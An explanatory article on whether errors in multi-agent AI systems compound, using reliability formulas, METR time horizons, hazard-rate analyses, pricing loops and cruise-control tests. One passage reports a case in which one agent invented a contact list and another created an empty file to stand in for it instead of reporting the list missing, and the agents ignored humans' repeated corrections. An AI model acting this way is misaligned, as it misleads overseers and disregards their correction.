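# Do errors in multi-agent AI systems grow exponentially or add up? Models and evidence of cascading failure

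## What does it mean to say that errors grow?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that work on one another's output. When one makes a mistake, the others may repeat it, build on it, enlarge it or correct it. Engineers, risk analysts and researchers disagree about which usually happens. Some write that errors compound or grow exponentially, others that they only add up, and some experimenters find that they fade. Much of the disagreement arises because people are measuring different things.

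### Agents and how they are connected

An agent is a program that takes actions or produces work with some autonomy. Most recent agents combine a large language model (a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next) with software that lets it search the web, run code or keep notes. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their outputs become one another's inputs or feed into a single result. They don't need to exchange messages. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, so a shared folder is enough.

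Such systems were less common in mid-2026 than the volume of writing about them suggests. The firms that Gradient Institute consulted for that report often had several agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, where one agent commonly splits a job among several workers. Some customer-service systems also pass a query through several stages, but usually only one agent is active at a time and each receives the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

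A small research team can serve as an example of all of them. It has a searcher that finds figures, an analyst that calculates with them, and a writer that drafts the answer. There are three basic ways to connect these agents.

In a chain, the searcher passes its findings to the analyst, and the analyst passes its results to the writer. The writer never receives the original source.

In a star, a fourth agent called the orchestrator divides the work and combines the results. The other three communicate only with the orchestrator, so a mistake by the searcher can reach the analyst only through it. The orchestrator's own mistakes can reach the other three at once.

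In a mesh, every agent reads what every other agent writes, often over several rounds. A mistake can then spread through the team by many routes, but every agent also has a chance to object to it. Real systems mix these patterns and add others, such as debates and votes.

### Four things that can grow

Suppose a user asks the team which of two cities has more people who cycle to work. The first city has 30,000 and the second has 20,000. The searcher misreads a table and reports 36,000 for the first city. The team works as a chain, so the analyst uses that figure to calculate that the first city leads by 16,000, or 80 percent. The true lead is 10,000, or 50 percent. The writer answers only that the first city has more cyclists, by about 16,000.

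| Measure | After the searcher | After the analyst | After the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in the latest document | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Size of the error, as a percentage of the true value | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Agents that hold the mistake | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Has the task failed? | – | – | No, the team named the right city |

The top row shows the number of errors, which rises and then falls. Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, researchers who count errors usually want the average over many runs, called the expected number of errors.

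Whether an error grows can depend on the unit used to measure it. The team is off by 6,000 cyclists from beginning to end, but its error as a percentage of the true value triples when the analyst subtracts one city's figure from the other's, because the true difference is only 10,000. An agent's gain is the size of the error it passes on divided by the size of the error it received, so the analyst's gain is 1 if the error is measured in cyclists and 3 if it is measured as a percentage.

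Measuring the share of agents that hold an error requires a rule for what counts as holding it. The writer, for example, never mentions the figure of 36,000, but its answer depends on that figure. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, so the writer would count. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not. The researchers planted one out-of-date notice about a data source in six popular software frameworks for building agent teams and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), the share rose one step at a time. In the stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), it jumped once the central agent had adopted the notice. In the meshes (AutoGen and CAMEL), nearly every agent had adopted it within three message steps.

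The last measure is the chance that the whole task fails, which is the fraction of failures over many runs. In the cycling example, the mistake reached every agent and the answer was still right. A much smaller mistake can make the answer wrong. If the second city had 29,000 cyclists and the searcher reported 28,500 for the first instead of 30,000, the error would be only 5 percent, but the team would name the wrong city. A run can also fail by producing no answer. Of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with none.

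Experiments also need to distinguish the size of an error's effect from failure. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran teams of agents in six arrangements on the same questions with and without a planted error. They scored, from 0 to 1, how far the content of each agent's output moved from its output in the matching run, and separately judged whether the final answer was correct. They warn that the 0 to 1 score is not a probability of failure. Average accuracy over the six arrangements fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when they gave a factual error to a single agent, and by 16 to 27 points when they put it in the task input that all the agents shared. A figure for "the effect of an error" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters measured and how many agents received the error at the start.

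### Shapes of growth

Once we choose a quantity to measure, we can ask how it changes from step to step. A step may be a handoff along a chain, a round of discussion in a mesh, or the addition of one more agent.

| Shape | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each step adds the same amount | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Quadratic | Each step adds more than the last, and the additions themselves rise by a fixed amount | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 |
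| Exponential | Each step multiplies by the same number, greater than 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Saturating | Growth is quick at first and levels off below a ceiling | 5%, 10%, 19%, 34%, 56%, 81%, 96% |
| Shrinking | Each step takes something away; here each halves what is left | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 |

In a longer version of the research chain, the same mistakes can show linear or quadratic growth, depending on how they are counted. Suppose each agent repeats all the mistakes it receives and adds one of its own. The sixth document then contains six mistakes, and the count per document grows linearly. The running total across all documents is 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21, which is quadratic. Growth is exponential only if each false statement leads to further false statements at the next step, which in turn lead to more.

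Two of the four quantities, the share of agents and the chance of failure, cannot pass 100 percent, so they cannot grow exponentially for long. But a saturating series can look exponential at first. The one in the table nearly doubles at each of its first three steps, so an observer who stopped there could not tell it from exponential growth. Records of real failures are often about that short. In the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the visible symptom of a mistake appeared a median of five recorded hops after its origin, and at most eight.

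Exponential growth can also be slow. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 1 percent a step goes 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, rounded to whole numbers, which looks like a straight line on a chart. A linear process that starts at 100 and adds 50 a step stays ahead of it for more than 500 steps. In everyday speech, though, "exponentially" often just means "a lot", and some writing about agents uses it that way too. People use "compound" and "cascade" even more loosely. When any of these words appears, readers need to check what is being multiplied, and by how much at each step.

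### The claims in dispute

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give one of the fuller statements of the view that errors get worse as they pass between agents, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published by the Gradient Institute. They call the problem "cascading reliability failures" and start with the uneven abilities of language models. A model may solve expert programming problems but fail at a simple web page, do worse after a slight change of wording, or lose track of earlier instructions as a conversation gets longer. An agent that seems competent can therefore make an elementary mistake without warning. A human colleague might question the odd result, but Reid and colleagues argue that the next agent typically accepts it and builds on it, as does the one after that. The first error becomes "amplified and compounded at each step" until the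 final output is nonsensical or dangerous.

They illustrate this with an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent hires trucks and warehouse space in three states. The company has committed millions before anyone notices the mistake.

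The forecast is ten times too high at the start, and the purchasing agent orders for exactly that number, so the error in units does not grow, but the number of wrong decisions does, and so does the money that depends on them. To test for this, Reid and colleagues suggest planting the same error in a simulation and measuring a "financial amplification factor", the total cost that follows from one wrong entry. Their claim is thus mainly about the size of the consequences, and they give no rate of growth. They use the word "exponentially" in the same chapter, but to describe the number of possible outcomes when several agents work together. They also allow that agents which vote or average their outputs can sometimes correct individual mistakes.

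The claim has since appeared in government advice. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the institute's later report, warns of "errors that cascade and amplify as information passes between agents". The full report describes a real case from mid-2025, in which four agents in a public experiment were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that there was no such list. The agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list had existed. All four looked for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. The list stayed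 at 93 names throughout, but the share of agents that believed in it grew until it included all four, and the wasted time grew with it.

Engineers who write about compounding usually mean a different quantity, the chance that a whole task succeeds. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly treats each agent as an independent trial and multiplies the chances. If each agent is right 98 percent of the time, a team of five gives a correct result about 90 percent of the time and a team of ten about 82 percent. *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, applies the same rule to ten steps at 95 percent each and gets roughly 60 percent. In *Compound failure*, the newsletter writer marekkowal compares a chain of agents to compound interest in reverse, with "the same mathematics". In the two worked calculations, no error grows or spreads from agent to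 agent, and the chance of success falls only because each added agent or step is another opportunity to fail.

Other researchers report that errors shrink. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had language models revise one another's answers in sequence and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for statements that lacked factual support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. They call the ratio of the last score to the first the amplification factor. Theirs was 0.644, and a value below 1 means that unsupported content decreased. The factor compares average levels of unsupported content per answer, not the chance that a task fails or the share of agents that hold a particular mistake. A separate score for factual accuracy fell slightly along the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

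## Does a chain of fallible steps fail exponentially?

The compounding calculations in engineers' articles rest on one multiplication. Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each of them wrong with probability p. It then gets any one step right with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, so that an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance of a run with no errors at all is

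(1 − p)^n

Reliability engineers call this Lusser's law, as O'Reilly notes.

The number of errors follows a simpler rule. Each step adds p errors on average, so n steps add np. With p at 1 percent, the two rules give these results:

| Steps | Chance of a flawless run | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 |

Both columns describe the same process. Each added step multiplies the chance of success by 0.99, which is exponential decay, and adds 0.01 to the expected number of errors, which is linear growth. The claims that reliability decays exponentially and that errors only add up can therefore both be true. The chance of failure goes from 10 to 63 to 95 percent, rising fastest at the start and levelling off as it approaches 100 percent, so it does not grow exponentially.

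Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how many steps a model can complete with a chosen chance of success s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(1 − p). For an even chance of success, a per-step error rate p of 1 percent allows 69 steps, and a rate of 0.1 percent allows 693. The achievable task becomes ten times as long, even though the improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks tiny on a test of single steps.

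### The four assumptions

The formula holds only if the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, any error makes the run fail, and nobody corrects errors. Under these assumptions, an agent that errs on 5 percent of steps would complete a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. Dropping the assumptions changes that figure a great deal.

If a checker catches and fixes 80 percent of the errors, the share of steps that end up wrong falls from 5 to 1 percent, and the chance of success rises from 36 to 82 percent. O'Reilly makes the same adjustment in its example of a ten-agent team, where catching 90 percent of the failures raises the chance of a correct result from 82 to 98 percent. In these examples, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the chain, but much more slowly. Voting at each step also lowers p, the chance that a step ends up wrong.

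Harmless errors also lower the effective error rate. If half of the errors counted in the 5 percent rate don't affect the final answer, like the searcher's misreading in the cycling example, the effective rate is 2.5 percent and the chance of a successful run is 60 percent.

The assumption of independence matters most when errors come in clusters. Suppose an agent running a twenty-step chain misunderstands its instructions in 5 percent of runs and gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Each step still has a 5 percent error rate, and the average is still one error per run, because one run in twenty contains twenty errors. But 95 percent of runs are flawless, and a longer chain is no riskier than a short one. Errors with a common cause across agents can produce the same pattern.

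Errors can also be spread more evenly across runs than chance would spread them. Suppose that every run contains exactly one error, which falls equally often at each of the 20 steps. The error rate per step is again 5 percent and the average is again one error per run, but now every run fails, whereas the usual formula gives a 64 percent chance of failure. The additive bound, or union bound, is the rule that the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the chances at each step, np. Here np is 100 percent, so this is the worst case the bound allows.

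So the additive rule gives a higher chance of failure than the exponential one, even though it sounds milder. In the usual formula, some errors occur in runs that already contain one, so they don't lower the success rate further. The additive bound allows for each error spoiling a different run. The two results are close when np is small. For ten steps with a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives a 9.6 percent chance of failure and the bound gives 10 percent.

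The last assumption is the constant rate. These three agents have about the same chance of getting through 20 steps without an error, but their error rates change in different ways:

| Error rate at each step | Flawless after 10 steps | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% at the first step, rising by 0.5 points a step | 76% | 34% | 1% |
| 5% throughout | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 28% divided by the number of the step | 41% | 34% | 28% |

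Only the second agent's success rate decays exponentially. The first agent looks the most reliable on short tasks but is almost useless on long ones. The third often fails early, but if it gets past the first few steps, it will probably continue. We therefore can't predict an agent's success rate at one task length from its success rate at another unless we know how its error rate changes along the way.

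### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task so simple that nearly every model gets the first step right. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

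Among the models that answered without first writing out any reasoning, the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The error rate per turn also rose as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong totals into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. This probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), almost overcame the effect of length over 100 turns but not the effect of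 past errors. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including an online shopping task.

Reasoning models, which learn through trial and reward to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. They may not have been detecting the errors, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns. Telling ordinary models to check their own work helped less.

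Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. When the models added up many words in a single turn, those that answered directly could handle no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so this is a weaker test of a true chain than the turn-by-turn version.

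Whether self-conditioning makes the number of errors grow exponentially depends on whether the model responds to the number of its past errors or to the share of earlier steps that went wrong. If the basic error rate is 1 percent and each past error adds 5 percentage points, the expected number of errors is 0.33 after 20 steps and 1.2 after 40, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for independent steps. That growth is close to exponential until the error rate nears 100 percent. If the model instead adds half the share of earlier steps that went wrong to the basic rate, the error rate settles near 2 percent, and the number of errors grows linearly, about twice as fast as with independent steps. Sinha and colleagues' comparison at turn 100 fits either rule, because the number and the share rise together at a fixed turn.

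Self-conditioning cannot affect the chance of a flawless run, because the record contains no errors for the model to imitate until the first mistake. After that, it makes the failed run worse and harder to recover. If the chance of a flawless run falls faster than the formula predicts, something else must be the cause.

On repetitive tasks, accuracy does fall faster than exponentially. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply at somewhere between about 10 and 300 items, although the models can read texts of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. It explains the drop with a statistical model in which correctness at each position depends on correctness at all the others. The structure of language models suggested this idea but does not imply it. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026)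 propose a different mechanism, in which small inaccuracies build up inside the network and produce a wrong answer only once their combined size crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers and closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many, but not all, tasks of this type.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the length of a task can change the error rate even on its early steps. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, 100 arithmetic problems. In each, the model started from a digit, multiplied it by a number from one list, added a number from another, and repeated this with the next pair. Each problem had a 48-step version and a 24-step version that was exactly its first half. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long version.

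Most of the difference came from the longer lists. When Zhao lengthened the lists but still asked for only 24 values, accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points. Starting a new task at step 25, from the correct value, returned the error rate to that of a short task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger gap between 48 and 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. The formula cannot account for this effect because it assumes that the first 24 steps are equally hard however many follow.

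### LeCun's argument about generated text

The most famous use of the formula was a prediction about language models. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if every token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, only 37 percent of 100-token answers would be correct.

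Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that this treats all tokens alike. Many errors are harmless, such as a clumsy synonym, and models often correct themselves further on. They divide an answer into k key tokens, where a mistake changes the meaning or the argument, and the rest, which become easier to predict as the text accumulates. The chance of a correct answer is then about

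(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds. If e_non is practically zero, only the number of key tokens matters. For an answer of 10,000 tokens with a 1 percent error rate on key tokens, the chance of success is 37 percent if k is the square root of n, and 82 percent if k never exceeds 20. LeCun's formula with the same error rate gives practically zero.

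This shows that the exponential conclusion depends on its assumptions, but not that the alternative is true. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted their formula to data. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. But if key tokens stay at 9 percent of the text, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Their argument needs the share of key tokens to shrink as texts get longer, which they assume but do not measure.

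The length of the tasks that models now complete is stronger evidence against the prediction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest had reached about 12 hours by March 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

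*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published that November, included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the achievable length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In one task, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

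ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would barely change the doubling time.

None of this disproves the formula. If we treat each minute of human work as a step, succeeding half the time on a 59-minute task means an error rate of about 1.2 percent a minute, and doing so on a 40-hour task means about 0.03 percent. LeCun's conclusion required the rate of fatal errors to stay high, and it has fallen by a factor of about 40 in less than two years. (METR changed its tasks in that time, so the comparison is rough.)

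### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results could be explained by treating each minute a person would need for a task as a step, with the same chance of failure at every step. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, having survived so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds at a quarter of tasks twice that long, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

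If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given how noisy the data were. For 99 percent reliability, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. The pattern fit people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 6 percent.

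Nine months later, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

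With a k of 0.6, long tasks look more achievable than they do under a constant hazard, but high reliability looks much harder to reach. An agent would succeed 6 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with 0.1 percent under a constant hazard. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would need tasks less than a thousandth as long as that horizon. Ord warned against relying on such figures, because the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does.

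Ord had already noted in 2025 that the average hazard can fall even when each task's hazard is constant, which weakens the evidence that hazards fall. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 1 percent a minute and the other half a constant 10 percent. At the start the average hazard is 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average is down to 1.6 percent. Something similar happens when researchers combine tasks of different difficulty into a single curve. Zhao simulated agents whose hazard was constant within each task but differed between tasks, and the usual analysis gave a k of 0.53.

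METR's tasks differ in how likely an agent is to succeed at them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its time horizon. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all of these tasks had the same chance of success, repeated runs would not agree so often.

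Zhao proves that METR's usual curve, which plots success against task length, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Running each task more than once helps to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, because runs agree more often when some tasks are harder than others. If every task had a 50 percent chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed half the time.

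Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For some of the strongest models, it seemed to rise. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, the rise appeared for all five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, and for three of the five that could be tested this way in the newer one. But the result is fragile, since the rise appeared for none of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that METR had timed with human workers.

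Both readings also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiment with lists of digits shows that this assumption can be false. When it is, a success curve makes the hazard seem to rise more steeply within a task than it really does.

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how many steps it involves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI and finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also leaves out work that splits easily into separate pieces, so its long tasks are not simply chains of short ones. For example, it would count a thousand one-hour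 mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Zhao recommends measuring the hazard within a task directly, by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and by using short and long tasks that begin with the same steps.

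## When does an error get larger each time it is passed on?

The formulas for chains of fallible steps treat each step as right or wrong. But many errors have a size. A forecast may be 10 percent too high, or a car may drive 6 miles per hour too slowly. Whether the size grows from one agent to the next depends mainly on the gain, which is the ratio of the error passed on to the error received.

### Gain and fresh errors

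Suppose that every agent in a chain multiplies the error it receives by the same gain g and then adds a fresh error of size ε. If e is the error that comes in, the error that goes out is

e(next) = g·e + ε

The first agent has no error to inherit, so it passes on ε. The second passes on gε + ε, the third g²ε + gε + ε, and so on. After n steps the sum is

e(n) = ε × (g^n − 1) / (g − 1)

or simply nε if g is exactly 1. With a fresh error of 1 at every step, the formula gives these sizes:

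| Gain | After 5 steps | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 | 7,344 |

With a gain of 0.8, the error never exceeds 5, because at that size each agent removes one unit of the old error and adds one unit of its own. The error stays bounded for any gain below 1 and grows exponentially for any gain above 1, such as 1.2. Errors add up linearly only if the gain is exactly 1.

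A short chain may not show whether the gain is above or below 1. After 20 steps, gains of 0.98, 1 and 1.02 produce errors of 17, 20 and 24, which would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment. After 200 steps, the errors are 49, 200 and 2,574.

These figures assume that all the fresh errors are in the same direction. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 20 steps is 1.7 for a gain of 0.8, 4.5 for a gain of 1, and 58 for a gain of 1.2. The typical error grows only with the square root of the number of steps when the gain is 1, but it still grows exponentially when the gain is above 1.

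Real agents have different gains, and the chain multiplies an early error by the product of all the gains that follow. A gain of 2 followed by one of 0.4 leaves the error at 0.8 of its original size. In the cycling example, the analyst's gain was 3 in percentage terms but the writer's was 1, so the error grew once and then stopped growing. Exponential growth requires the geometric mean of the gains to stay above 1 as the chain gets longer. The gain may also depend on the size of the error. If agents notice large errors more readily than small ones, the gain falls as the error grows, and growth may stop by itself.

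Experimenters have to separate inherited error from new error to measure a gain. Jamshidi and colleagues' amplification factor doesn't separate them, because the last score includes any unsupported statements that the later agents added.

### Loops

In a loop, an error returns to the agent that made it. Two agents that revise each other's drafts form a loop, as do trading programs that react to one another's prices. Each trip around the loop multiplies the error by the product of the agents' gains. The error dies away if this product is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The growth continues for as long as the loop runs, and a loop of only two agents can run for hundreds of rounds.

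Two booksellers on Amazon created such a loop in 2011, which the biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

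The product of the two multipliers is 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled about every three days. By the end of Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, after eight more rounds.

Both rules make some sense on their own. Eisen thought that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, at a price its markup could cover. Profnath's rule lowered the price a little each time, but profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21 percent to stop the growth. Any starting price would have grown, so the loop didn't need an initial mistake. From $100, the price would have reached its peak in about 52 days.

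According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath eventually noticed the climb. On April 19 its price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. That is again 1.2706 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was still using its old multiplier. The correction removed the accumulated error, but prices would have climbed again if profnath had gone back to its old rule.

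### Braking in a line of cars

Some of the most direct measurements of gain come from road tests of adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a car at a chosen speed but slows it to keep a gap to the car ahead. If the first car in a line brakes briefly, the second reacts to the first, the third to the second, and so on. The size of the error is the drop in speed. Engineers call the line string stable if such disturbances shrink as they travel backwards, and string unstable if they can grow. Unstable lines can produce traffic jams with no visible cause.

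Disturbances grow because cars react late. When the car ahead slows, the following car briefly keeps its old speed and the gap closes, so it must then drop below the leader's speed to open the gap again. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, analyse a simple model in which each car adjusts its speed to suit its current gap. The line is string stable, meaning that disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car, only if the time gap between cars is at least twice the time constant of that adjustment. A car with a time constant of one second would need to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead.

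In the same model, a car behind a steady leader settles back to the right speed and distance whatever its time gap. Every car can therefore recover completely from a disturbance and still pass on a larger one to the car behind. Testing only whether one car recovers would miss this growth.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove each car behind a leader that changed speed in set patterns, for more than 1,200 miles in total, and fitted a mathematical model to the car's responses. According to the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes back through a line of such cars.

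The researchers then put seven identical cars in a line behind a computer-controlled leader, all at 50 miles per hour and at the shortest following distance. The leader slowed by 6 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25, at which point it fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control and returned control to the driver. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final disturbance as 19 miles per hour, which is how much it had grown.)

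If all seven cars had the same gain, it was about 1.23. The first and last figures alone would fit linear growth of 2.7 miles per hour per car equally well, so the case for exponential growth rests on the model, in which each car multiplies small disturbances. The model underestimated the amplification, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 miles per hour. The growth could not have continued for long, because a car travelling at 50 miles per hour can slow by at most 50, and seven more cars with the same gain would turn a drop of 25 into one of 104.

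The growth rate varied widely between car models. In Gunter and colleagues' simulations, one model's cruise control, at its shortest following distance, switched itself off in lines of more than four cars, while another's kept working in lines of up to 15. For most models, a longer following distance slowed the growth.

A string-unstable car amplifies only some disturbances. A car's gain depends on how quickly the speed of the car ahead rises and falls, and the car is string unstable if its gain exceeds 1 for some of these patterns. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) studied a 2015 luxury electric car whose cruise control was string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

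*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2024) estimated each car's highest gain directly from recorded speeds, without fitting a model of how the car follows the one ahead. It used 2019 tests with five cars on a test road in Sweden and ten on a circular track in Hungary. The longest time gap consistently gave lower gains than the shortest, even in the same make and model. People drove the cars themselves only in some of the Swedish tests, where 87.5 percent of the estimates were below 1. The method assumes that a car responds in proportion to the size of the disturbance, which real drivers and controllers may not do.

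Human drivers, however, sometimes amplify disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track with no obstacles, and small variations in speed grew into a traffic jam. In a similar experiment with 21 cars, the waves largely disappeared once one car switched to an automatic controller that kept a long gap. Because the cars form a loop, one car that strongly damps disturbances can offset many that amplify them slightly. If 20 drivers each had a gain of 1.05, their combined gain would be 2.65, and adding one car with a gain below 0.38 would bring the gain around the whole loop below 1.

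In November 2023, Donà, Mattas and colleagues drove three cars with advanced driver assistance for about 3,000 kilometres in Germany (*Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, 2024). One car introduced a fresh error because it could not hold a constant speed even when the car ahead did. Its speed swung by about 0.9 metres per second either side of the average, once every 27 seconds, and the car behind it failed to damp the swing. The researchers then simulated lines of cars behind a leader with this fault. The fault raised the average strength of acceleration and braking by 50 percent in a line of five cars and by 111 percent in a line of 20. They caution that real cars may ignore small changes in the speed ahead, in which case the simulation exaggerates the effect.

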